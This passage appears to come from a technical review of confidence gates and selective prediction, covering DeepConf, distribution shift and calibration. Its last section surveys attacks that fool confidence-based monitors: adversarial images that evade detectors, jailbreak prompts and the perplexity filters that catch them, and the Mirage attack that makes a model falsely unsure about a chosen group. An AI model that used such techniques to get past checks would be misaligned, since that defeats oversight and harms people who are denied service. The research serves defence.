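Token probabilities can also help choose among several attempts at the same problem. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) describes DeepConf, which samples many reasoning attempts, keeps the most confident share, and takes a vote weighted by confidence. Keeping only the top 10 percent suits problems where few attempts are likely to be right.

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) sets out how DeepConf scores an attempt. At each token, it takes the k most likely candidates and computes

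token confidence = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + … + log p_k).

With two candidates, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.3, and two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.7. The first score is higher because the unlikely candidate has a very negative logarithm. DeepConf then averages the token confidences over a sliding window and scores the attempt by the lowest average. This score reflects the weakest stretch of reasoning, whereas the probability of the final answer is usually close to 1 by the time the model writes it.

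Suppose six attempts give the answer 12, each with a confidence of 1.5, and four give 15, each with a confidence of 2.4. A plain vote chooses 12. A vote weighted by confidence chooses 15, by 9.6 to 9.0, and so does a filter that keeps the most confident 40 percent of attempts. If 12 is correct and the confident attempts share a mistake, both methods replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The lowest window average also tends to fall as an attempt gets longer, because the minimum is taken over more windows. The score may therefore favour short attempts even when the model is equally confident in a long one. DeepConf leaves some attempts out of the vote, but it still answers every problem. A developer who wants it to abstain has to add a threshold, for instance on the winning answer's share of the vote.

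### Stopping a robot

Robots that learn from human demonstrations need a similar check while they work. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a detector that scores how far the robot's most recent observations and movements depart from normal successful operation. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set using successful runs. The detector needs no examples of failed surgery, but because it measures how unfamiliar the behavior is, an unusual movement that does no harm can also trigger it.

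Repeated checks make the threshold harder to set. If a detector makes 200 independent checks in a run, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, it will interrupt about 18 percent of successful runs. Neighbouring checks use mostly the same data, so the true figure is probably lower, but developers should still measure false alarms per run.

### The reviewers' workload

Even an effective gate can leave most of the work to people. The Dutch mammography system sent 62 percent of examinations to two radiologists, and the endoscopy gate withheld three quarters of its cases. The withheld cases are also harder. In the Dutch study, the software's AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.96 for certain predictions and 0.87 for uncertain ones.

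Automating easy cases saves a smaller share of the work than the coverage, because easy cases take less time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women in Germany. Software tagged clearly normal examinations and warned radiologists who had overlooked a highly suspicious one. Radiologists using the software spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other. Of the examinations they read, 59 percent were tagged as normal, but removing these would save only about 46 percent of their reading time.

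### Reliance on released outputs

People may check an output less carefully once a gate has passed it. The German study hints at this. The software tagged every examination, but only radiologists who chose to use it saw the tags. Among examinations tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 (0.13 per 1,000) when at least one of the two readers used the software, and 25 in 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000) when neither did. Radiologists who saw the tag may have missed cancers they would otherwise have found.

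The numbers are too small to settle this, and the radiologists' choice of when to use the software was not random. The group using it found 17.6 percent more cancers after adjustment for differences between the groups, so any harm from the normal tags was smaller than the benefit of the system as a whole. The radiologists accepted only 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, and those led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers.

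In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from ear images, first alone and then with the AI's recommendation, which was shown without a gate. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI's recommendation differed from the correct first diagnosis in only 13 of those 46 cases, so following bad advice can explain at most those 13 errors.

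Professors accepted the AI's recommendation in 66 percent of the cases where it disagreed with them, and residents in 80 to 84 percent. Accepting was usually right, since 96 percent of the resulting diagnoses were correct. If the software were less accurate, accepting its recommendations as readily would do more damage, especially among less experienced staff. Hiding doubtful recommendations could reduce that damage, but it might also make people more willing to trust the wrong ones that remain.

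### Accuracy gaps between groups

In 2021 Erik Jones and colleagues showed on five image and text datasets that withholding low-confidence predictions can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell as the system withheld more predictions. The problem was worst when the classifier relied on a misleading clue. For example, a classifier that identifies waterbirds by the water behind them will be confidently wrong about a waterbird on land, so the system will not withhold that prediction.

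Suppose a classifier is confident about 700 of 900 cases from a majority group and 40 of 100 from a minority group, and the gate releases only these.

| Group | Accuracy without gate | Coverage | Accuracy of released outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 91.8% | 78% | 98% |
| Minority | 56% | 40% | 50% |
| Everyone | 88.2% | 74% | 95.4% |

The gate raises overall accuracy by 7 percentage points, but people in the minority group get fewer answers, and a larger share of those answers are wrong.

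Jones and colleagues also found that a gate improved accuracy for every group if training had already made the classifier about equally accurate across groups. In the same year, Joshua Lee and colleagues proposed training the model so that a given confidence implies the same accuracy in every group. Abhin Shah and colleagues extended this approach to numerical predictions in 2022. These remedies require group labels during training, which a developer may not have or may not be allowed to collect.

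Unequal coverage can matter even if the released outputs are equally accurate. In the Dutch mammography study, the software was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. Two radiologists would still read those women's mammograms, so the burden falls mainly on the radiologists. In a service that leaves withheld cases unanswered, the same pattern would give one group less help than others.

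## Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or tune a system and the data it receives in use, such as scans from a new machine or customer questions about a new product. It breaks the exchangeability that the threshold guarantees depend on, so a gate that stayed within its error limit in testing may exceed it after deployment.

### Changed inputs, new classes and changed frequencies

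| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | which inputs are common | the set of classes | a wildlife camera moves to another forest |
| New classes | some inputs belong to no class the model knows | the known classes | a species missing from the training data appears |
| Changed class frequencies | how common each class is | what members of each class look like | deer become rare after a hard winter |

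Researchers use conflicting names for types of distribution shift. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, call new classes "label shift", a term that many others use for changed class frequencies. Heng and Soh call new classes "semantic shift". A change in the inputs is usually called "covariate shift", but definitions of that term vary too. Heng and Soh require only that the set of possible labels stay the same, while *Learning When to Stop* (2026) also requires that each input keep the same correct label. Any remedy that reuses old labels needs this stricter definition.

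A change in class frequencies can make a confidence score wrong even if the model has learned perfectly what each class looks like. Suppose a test result is nine times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, a patient with this result has a 90 percent chance of being sick. In a clinic where one patient in ten is sick, the odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1, so the chance is 50 percent. A model trained at the first clinic would still give a confidence of 0.90 at the second.

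Distribution shift can also be a change in the list of options a system is given to choose from. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on lists with the options reordered, reworded or extended, and on lists without the right option.

### When only the mix changes

Suppose a gate releases answers to 80 percent of easy cases, with an error rate of 1 percent, and to 40 percent of hard cases, with an error rate of 15 percent. The share of easy cases then falls from 90 to 40 percent, and nothing else changes. The table gives the results per 1,000 cases.

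| | 90% easy | 40% easy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy answers released (errors) | 720 (7.2) | 320 (3.2) |
| Hard answers released (errors) | 40 (6) | 240 (36) |
| Coverage | 76% | 56% |
| Selective risk | 1.7% | 7.0% |

The gate withholds more answers after the change, but selective risk still quadruples. A developer with a 2 percent limit on selective risk would have approved this gate based on the original data. The model and the score are no worse on any given case than before.

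A new threshold can often fix this kind of failure, as long as most of the answers a stricter threshold removes are still wrong. If wrong answers score as high as right ones, every threshold gives about the same error rate, and the developer needs a different score. Coverage, the error rate at the current threshold, and how well the score ranks answers are therefore worth checking separately for changes.

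Cattelan and Silva looked at the ranking for many ImageNet classifiers. Their normalised AURC got clearly worse under shift for every model, but the classifiers' lower accuracy explained this decline. The models with the best ranking on ordinary images tended to have the best ranking on shifted ones.

### Calibration gets worse as the shift grows

The best-known early evidence on calibration comes from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, each at five strengths. As the distortions got stronger, accuracy fell and calibration error rose. The table shows the expected calibration error across the 80 distorted versions of each test set.

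| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Dropout here means averaging predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. Temperature scaling helped, but its single parameter was fitted on undistorted pictures, and its error grew quickly as the pictures became more distorted. Ensembles performed best on the stronger distortions, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

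When Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in online advertising data by randomly replacing category codes, temperature scaling slightly raised the median calibration error, from 0.097 to 0.113. In a test on bacterial DNA, they mixed sequences from ten known classes with sequences from 60 unknown ones. Among predictions with confidence of at least 0.9, even the best method was right less than 65 percent of the time.

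Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, showed how distribution shift affects a gate. They trained BERT, an older language model, to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset, then tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. When the model's confidence was 0.6, it was right about 80 percent of the time on SQuAD and 45 percent of the time on the other datasets. A gate that uses only this confidence would accept both groups of answers or reject both.

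To address this, they built a small error predictor that used the passage length, the answer length and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD and one of the other datasets, then tested it with a third dataset that was not used in training.

| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 48.2% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and other shifted data | 56.1% |
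| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

The predictor had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source. It helped when the questions came from several sources, because it lowered confidence in unfamiliar answers relative to familiar ones. Extra training data from either of two datasets built from web pages improved results on the other, but no extra dataset helped much with questions that required combining several facts.

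### Abstention with changed images and new classes

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared confidence scores by how well they detected actual errors, because a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input. The tests included damaged images, new subtypes of known classes and new classes. Plain softmax probability performed best overall, ahead of many methods designed to detect errors or unfamiliar inputs.

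Liang and colleagues later found that the logit margin did better on ImageNet. They had found only one earlier use of it for rejecting a neural network's outputs, in a 1989 system for reading handwritten digits, so the 2022 comparison probably did not include it. The table shows the average selective risk of the classifier EVA, in percent, over coverages up to 10 percent. Each column after the first adds images to the ordinary test set.

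| Score | Ordinary images | With damaged images | With new classes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Softmax probability | 3.20 | 4.52 | 13.1 | 5.21 |
| Energy | 8.13 | 12.8 | 27.3 | 14.1 |

Softmax probability performed worst on new classes. As the threshold rose and coverage approached zero, the error rate climbed almost to its level without a gate, so a developer who kept raising the threshold to reduce the error rate would eventually increase it. With the margin, the error rate kept falling as the threshold rose.

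The last column looks easier than the one before it mainly because damaged images outnumber images from new classes by about 55 to 1, so the new classes barely affect the result. A single figure for performance "under shift" depends heavily on such proportions, and users may encounter different ones.

The margin's advantage does not extend to every task. On wildlife photographs from new locations, the margin's AURC was 0.100 and softmax probability's was 0.101, while the energy score was by far the worst of the four measures at 0.344. On reviews by new customers, softmax probability was slightly better than the margin, at 0.140 against 0.142. Together with Heng and Soh's findings on shifted images, these results make the margin a sensible default for image classifiers.

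### What language models learn about their own accuracy

A language model trained to predict its own accuracy may learn to do so only for questions similar to its training data. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, the model had to predict the probability it would assign to the correct option. Before training, the models' verbally stated confidence correlated at only 0.04 with this probability. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics excluded from training.

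The researchers then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities / log(number of options).

Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest evenly among three others. The correct option has a probability of 0.017, but consistency is 0.82. A confidence score that follows consistency would release this wrong answer for most thresholds.

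On the science and medical questions, trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlations were 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was often confident on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the pattern reversed, and the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

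The confidence of models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency instead of accuracy on science and medical questions. The further a test question was from the most similar training questions, the more closely the trained confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains only part of the difference.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns how well it performs on familiar topics but not on unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar topics, its confidence would then depend only on how strongly it favours an answer, and it can favour a false answer as strongly as a true one. This consistency is still a useful score, because models usually favour right answers more strongly than wrong ones. But a developer who can see the option probabilities can compute it without any training, so the training may add little on unfamiliar topics.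 The evidence covers fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, and the study measured correlations but did not test a rule for deciding which answers to trust.

Distribution shift can also be a change in style. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested a probe, a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activity, on medical questions in several language styles. The probe's average AUROC was 6 to 11 points higher than that of agreement between sampled answers, and 13 to 31 points higher than that of token entropy. P(True) was about as good as the probe on the two larger models, and its results varied less between styles. On those models, the probe's remaining advantage is that it gives a score before the model writes an answer.

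Saeed and colleagues tested whether thresholds set with Learn then Test still hold error rates within a chosen limit under shift. They used language models that choose from a list of options, with an error limit of 10 percent and δ = 0.1, which allows the limit to be exceeded in a tenth of tests, or about three of 27, even without shift. With a score trained to predict errors from several signs of uncertainty, the error rate exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, close to what the guarantee allows. With the highest option probability and a threshold set in the same way, it exceeded the limit in 5 to 15. The trained score's training data included two other shifted datasets, which may have helped, as in Kamath and colleagues' experiment.

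### Why unlabelled data cannot certify accuracy

Suppose a company's classifier starts receiving messages about a new product and sends them all to the billing department with high confidence. Every answer is right if billing handles the product, and wrong if a new department does. The messages, the classifier's choices and the confidence scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation from them can distinguish the two. A procedure that certified a low error rate in the first case would wrongly certify it in the second.

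*Learning When to Stop* notes that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about the change or freedom to abstain. PQ learning, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses unlabelled new inputs to decide which of them to abstain on. A related approach can reject the entire new dataset. PQ learning still assumes that the labelling rule is unchanged, so it would not solve the billing problem.

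### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the labelling rule is unchanged, old labels can be used to estimate the error rate on new data. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to a density ratio:

weight = density of this input in the new data / density of this input in the calibration data.

The method has four steps:

1. Collect unlabelled inputs from the new source.
2. Train a classifier to tell them apart from the calibration inputs, using equal numbers of each. If it gives an input a probability q of being new, q / (1 − q) estimates the weight.
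3. Run the gate on the labelled calibration cases.
4. Divide the total weight of the released errors by the total weight of all released answers.

In the example of easy and hard cases, easy cases get a weight of 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44, and hard ones get 0.6 / 0.1, or 6. The 720 easy and 40 hard answers released during calibration have a total weight of 560. Their errors have a total weight of 39.2, so the estimated error rate is 7.0 percent, which is correct for the new mix.

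The estimate depends mostly on 40 hard answers. The 760 weighted answers carry only about as much information as 198 unweighted ones, according to a standard formula that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. The method also fails if some new inputs have no counterpart in the calibration data, because weighting cannot make up for missing examples. A guarantee that assumes exact weights may not hold when the weights are estimated.

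When class frequencies change, the weight for each class is its new frequency divided by its old frequency. A developer can estimate the new frequencies from the classifier's own predictions. Suppose the classifier labels 90 percent of urgent messages and 10 percent of routine ones as urgent. If it now labels half of all messages as urgent, the true share of urgent messages, π, must satisfy 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.5, so π is 50 percent. This method requires that the messages within each class look the same as before and that no new class has appeared.

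### Adding an input gate

An output gate can release a confident answer even when the input comes from a new class. A developer can add an input gate and release an answer only if both the familiarity score and the confidence score clear their thresholds. Setting the familiarity threshold requires no new data, but whether the input gate is worth adding depends on how often the model is wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

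Suppose an output gate releases answers to 700 familiar inputs, 14 of them wrong, and to 50 unfamiliar inputs. An input gate would stop 90 percent of the answers to unfamiliar inputs and 5 percent of the answers to familiar inputs, including 5 percent of the wrong ones.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Error rate, output gate only | Error rate, both gates | Errors avoided | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
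| New classes, all wrong | 8.5% | 2.7% | 46 | 34 |
| Known classes, 90% right | 2.5% | 2.1% | 5 | 75 |

The second gate is clearly useful for inputs from new classes, but when the classes are known, it also stops inputs that the model would have handled correctly. Kamath and colleagues' model answered 40 to 48 percent of questions correctly in four of the five unfamiliar datasets, so stopping all of these questions would have been too cautious.

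Merging the two scores into one has a similar problem. Saeed and colleagues left the distance from familiar data out of their error predictor because large distances coincided with errors under some shifts but not others. They instead used it to choose among several thresholds, with a stricter one for unfamiliar inputs, but this made little difference. In Liang and colleagues' test, a score that combined softmax probability with a measure of familiarity did slightly worse than softmax alone when new classes were present (AURC 0.137 against 0.126).

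### Monitoring coverage

Coverage is easy to monitor because measuring it requires no labels. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) computes a lower limit on coverage that should hold with high probability on data from the original source. If coverage in a batch of new cases falls below the limit, the data have probably changed.

If expected coverage is 76 percent, coverage in a batch of 200 cases has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the fall to 56 percent in the earlier example would be unmistakable. But monitoring coverage cannot show whether the error rate has changed. Suppose a new kind of case replaces the original 10 percent of hard cases, and the gate still accepts 40 percent of them, but half of the accepted answers are wrong. Coverage stays at 76 percent while selective risk rises from 1.7 to 3.6 percent.

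Counting how often the model predicts each label can catch changes that other monitors miss. Saeed and colleagues compared the counts in windows of 50 cases with their usual values and detected 95 to 99 percent of changes in class frequencies that detectors based on confidence or on distance from familiar data had missed. They set the alarm so that at most 5 percent of unchanged streams would trigger it. After an alarm, their system switches to a stricter threshold, a reasonable precaution while people label some of the new cases.

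### Recalibrating on new labels

Labelling data from the new source is the most reliable remedy, because it measures the current error rate without assuming anything about how the data changed. This works only if the labelled cases are a random sample of the new data and the data does not change again soon afterwards. Without this step, a selector can do worse than never answering, as happened when Terven and colleagues calibrated one on TriviaQA and applied it to NQ-Open without refitting.

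A developer can check the current threshold by labeling only answers that the gate releases, but considering a lower threshold also requires labels for withheld answers. If 7 of 100 released answers are wrong, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 13 percent. If 21 of 300 are wrong, it is just under 10 percent. A few dozen labels can therefore reveal a serious failure but can't certify a strict limit on the error rate.

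Developers may also be able to use new labels to improve the model. When Kamath and colleagues had 2,000 labelled questions from the same source as the unfamiliar test questions, retraining the question-answering model worked better than training an error predictor, with an AURC of 0.164 against 0.179. When the labelled questions came from a different unfamiliar source, the error predictor did better, with 0.185 against 0.196. After retraining, the developer has to set the threshold again on other labelled cases.

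## Deliberate manipulation of confidence scores

A confidence score that works on ordinary errors may fail against an adversary who alters inputs or the model itself to make the gate decide wrongly. A score is useful on ordinary errors if most of them get low values, but an adversary searches for the rare cases where a wrong answer scores high or a right one scores low.

Suppose a gate withholds 99.9 percent of wrong answers. An adversary tries 1,000 altered inputs that all produce wrong answers, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Someone with a copy of the model can do much better than guessing, because they can calculate how each change to the input affects the score. The threshold guarantees don't apply to these attacks, since they assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration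 cases.

### Wrong answers with high confidence

An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. For images, researchers usually limit how much each colour value may change, for example to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see.

If the altered image barely crosses the boundary between two labels, the top two classes are nearly tied, and a gate based on the margin may well withhold the answer. But Carlini and Wagner (2017) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that the adversary can also control how far the wrong class leads. If the adversary makes that lead large, the model gives the wrong label with high confidence.

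There was an early hope that generative models would expose such images. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, trained a PixelCNN on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and found that it gave adversarial examples much lower likelihoods. They turned the likelihood into a test by computing

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of training images and T is how many of them have a likelihood no higher than the new image's. With 50,000 training images, an image with T = 499 gets p = 0.01, which suggests that it didn't come from the training distribution.

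Random noise also lowered the likelihood, although it reduced the classifier's accuracy much less. The test therefore detected changes to an image rather than errors in its label. The drop in likelihood fits the entropy explanation of the house-number result, since noise makes an image more complex.

PixelDefend makes small changes to an image to raise its likelihood before passing it to the classifier. Song and colleagues reported that this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest attack from 32 to 70 percent. They considered it impractical to attack PixelDefend and the classifier together, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack that worked. It reduced accuracy to 9 percent when PixelDefend was used with an ordinary classifier, compared with the 46 percent originally reported. Similar attacks defeated six other defences from the same conference.

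Detectors that only flag altered images did no better. Carlini and Wagner tested ten and found that adversaries who knew how a detector worked could evade every one. One detector caught 98 percent of altered handwritten digits when the adversary ignored it, but an attack that took it into account always succeeded and needed only about 10 percent more distortion. A detector's results therefore mean little without tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

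It might still seem that withholding an altered image should be much easier than labelling it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the two are closely linked. Suppose a gated classifier labels an original image correctly and, for every alteration up to size ε, either gives the right label or abstains. One can then build a classifier without abstention that withstands alterations up to ε/2:

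1. If the gated classifier labels the altered image, use that label.
2. If it abstains, search within a distance of ε/2 for an image that it does label, and use that label instead.

The search always succeeds because the original image is within ε/2. It can't return a wrong label, since every image it considers is within ε of the original. The search would take far too long in practice, so the proof doesn't rule out good detectors, but researchers can use it to check claims about them. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Tramèr argues that people should be suspicious of such results, because a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power.

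Adversarial training, which includes altered inputs in the training data, is the main way to make classifiers harder to fool, but it doesn't necessarily make their confidence scores better for deciding which outputs to trust. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many versions of adversarial training under the same conditions. Several improved accuracy under attack but made confidence scores worse at ranking correct outputs above errors, so errors with high confidence could still be accepted.

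Their own method, Evidential Adversarial Training, has the network output an amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the class probabilities. With three classes, evidence of 8, 0 and 0 gives a top probability of 9/11, or 0.82, while evidence of 1, 0 and 0 gives only 0.50. Training discourages large changes in the logarithm of each amount plus 1 when someone alters the input. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, no probability can change by more than a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22, but training does not guarantee that the changes stay this small under a new attack. On CIFAR-10, the method achieved a better tradeoff between accuracy and selective performance than earlier methods.

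### Perplexity filters on prompts

A similar method for language models flags prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a model assigns low probability. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested this on prompts containing gibberish strings generated by a computer search to override a model's refusals. The 2023 paper reports that the filter caught all of these prompts but also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions.

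Text can be improbable for many reasons other than manipulation. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics.

Fluent attacks can pass a filter that removes high-perplexity text. In a test on financial documents in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), the adversarial passages had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for the non-adversarial ones, so the filter would mostly have removed non-adversarial text.

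### Attacks on the ranking alone

An adversary can also make a gate useless without changing any predictions. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) altered ImageNet pictures to lower the classifier's confidence when it was right and raise it when it was wrong, discarding any change that would have affected the predicted label. The table shows the AURC of two classifiers when the adversary could see their predicted labels but not their internal workings.

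| Largest change, as a share of the colour scale | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.070 | 0.069 |
| 0.05% | 0.142 | 0.079 |
| 0.5% | 0.437 | 0.185 |
| 5% | 0.457 | 0.301 |

Accuracy stayed at 76.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 77.7 percent for EfficientNet-B0, so someone who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the manipulation. Changes of up to 0.5 percent made ResNet-50's confidence scores much worse than an arbitrary ranking of its predictions, which would have an AURC of about 0.24. ResNet-50 was probably affected more than EfficientNet-B0 because the adversary worked out the changes on ten other ResNet-50 networks. When the adversary had full access to the classifier itself, changes within the same limit produced an AURC of 0.555, close to the worst possible value of about 0.58.

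Other ways of estimating confidence were also vulnerable. An ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks held up better than a single one, but its AURC still rose from 0.064 to 0.279 with changes of up to 0.5 percent. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network that learns during training when to abstain. At 78 percent coverage on CIFAR-10, its error rate among released answers rose from 0.67 to 8.29 percent, which is higher than its 6.46 percent error rate without any gate. The highest possible rate at that coverage is 8.3 percent, so the gate was releasing practically every wrong answer.

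The attack requires knowing which predictions are right, though an adversary could make a good guess using another accurate model. An adversary might also not care which predictions are right. For example, someone who wants a lender to lose money could raise confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

Monitoring coverage might reveal some of these attacks. If most answers are right and the adversary lowers the scores of the right ones, a system with a fixed threshold will withhold more answers than usual. An adversary who only raises the scores of a few wrong answers would be harder to notice.

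The same weakness exists in newer models that answer questions about images. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested seven confidence scores on four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using three sets of questions. They changed the images' colour values by at most 8 steps out of 255 and required the model's full answer to stay unchanged.

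Before the attack, the median AUROC of the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. Afterwards it was never above 0.09, so wrong answers nearly always ranked above right ones. For this attack, the adversary must know which answers are right. When the adversary instead treated confident answers as right, the median was between 0.29 and 0.44 for the two scores tested this way, still worse than chance.

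Khanmohammadi and colleagues also set a gate's threshold to release 10 percent of wrong answers on unaltered images, and kept that threshold during the attack. In the worst case, the gate released 84.8 percent of the wrong answers it had previously withheld. On one test where half of the model's answers were right, accuracy among released answers fell from 74.4 to 18.2 percent, far below the accuracy of releasing every answer.

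They tried to train more robust scores from the models' internal activity, but these scores were much less useful on unaltered images. For one model, the strongest training raised the AUROC under attack from 0.061 to 0.385, still below chance, and lowered it on unaltered images from 0.865 to 0.629.

Asking a separate model to judge the answer worked better, but only while the adversary had no access to that model.

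| Adversary's access to the separate model | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None | 0.571 |
| Can see its scores | 0.480 |
| Can see its internal workings | 0.287 |

Keeping the scoring model private helps, because the altered images in this study did not transfer well between models. It may not be enough, however, because Galil and El-Yaniv's attacks did much of their damage using substitute models. Strong JPEG compression before the model processed the images also helped somewhat, removing between a quarter and two thirds of the range over which the adversary could move a score. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not test agreement between sampled answers in their main experiments. On long answers, some scores stayed above chance for two of the four models.

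*The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends label-preserving attacks beyond images to neural networks that classify parts of a graph, such as accounts linked by transactions.

The confidence a language model states in words is also easy to disturb. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, made small changes to prompts, such as typos and synonyms, or added distracting words. This lowered average stated confidence by up to 30 percent, and most of the defences they tried didn't help. However, many answers changed too, so the results don't separate damage to the confidence ranking from changes in the answers. The results also come mainly from older models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo.

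### Lowering confidence to refuse service

The organisation that runs a gate can abuse it as well. Suppose a lender wants to avoid certain applicants but fears rejecting them would attract a regulator's attention. It could make its model output low confidence scores for them, so the gate sends them to a slow and demanding manual review. Many would give up, and the lender could say it was only being careful.

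*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is possible with an attack called Mirage, which trains a model to be unsure about a chosen group while still predicting the right label. Because the predictions stay accurate, an audit that checks only accuracy does not reveal the attack. The paper's lender example is hypothetical, not a documented case.

A calibration check can reveal the manipulation, because the model is right about the chosen people far more often than its confidence suggests. But a dishonest operator could give the auditor false confidence values, and even an honest one may not want to hand over its model. The proposed audit, Confidential Guardian, solves this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data:

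1. The operator commits to one model, which it can't secretly replace during the audit.
2. It runs the model on labelled reference cases and proves that each confidence value really came from that model.
3. It groups the cases into bins by confidence and proves that the difference between accuracy and average confidence is below a set limit in every bin.

The auditor learns only whether the model passed. The table shows how the Mirage attack affected four models. The last column is the difference between accuracy and confidence in the bin where the attack placed the chosen group.

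| Prediction | Chosen group | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Difference in the affected bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | under 35, low credit score, home improvement loan | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Income above $50,000 | married, in professional jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph | white men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
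| Type of object | willow trees | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |

Accuracy barely changed, but calibration got worse in all four cases. The bins matter because a small group has little effect on the overall ECE. The willows made up 1 percent of the images, so changing their confidence scores can't move the ECE by more than 0.02. The much larger rise in the table suggests that the training also changed confidence scores for other images. A more precise attack might leave the overall ECE almost unchanged.

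Even the calibration error of a single bin can understate the manipulation. The target confidence for the chosen loan applicants was 0.6, but the model was right about 94 percent of them, a gap of 0.34 between confidence and accuracy. The gap for the whole bin was only 0.11, presumably because it also contained applicants for whom low confidence was justified. Checking calibration separately for groups that might face discrimination would make such an attack harder to hide.

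An operator can also weaken the attack, but this makes it less useful. When Rabanser and colleagues did so on the loan data, the difference in the affected bin fell from 0.11 to 0.04. The chosen applicants' confidence then overlapped much more with everyone else's, so no threshold could separate the two groups as well.

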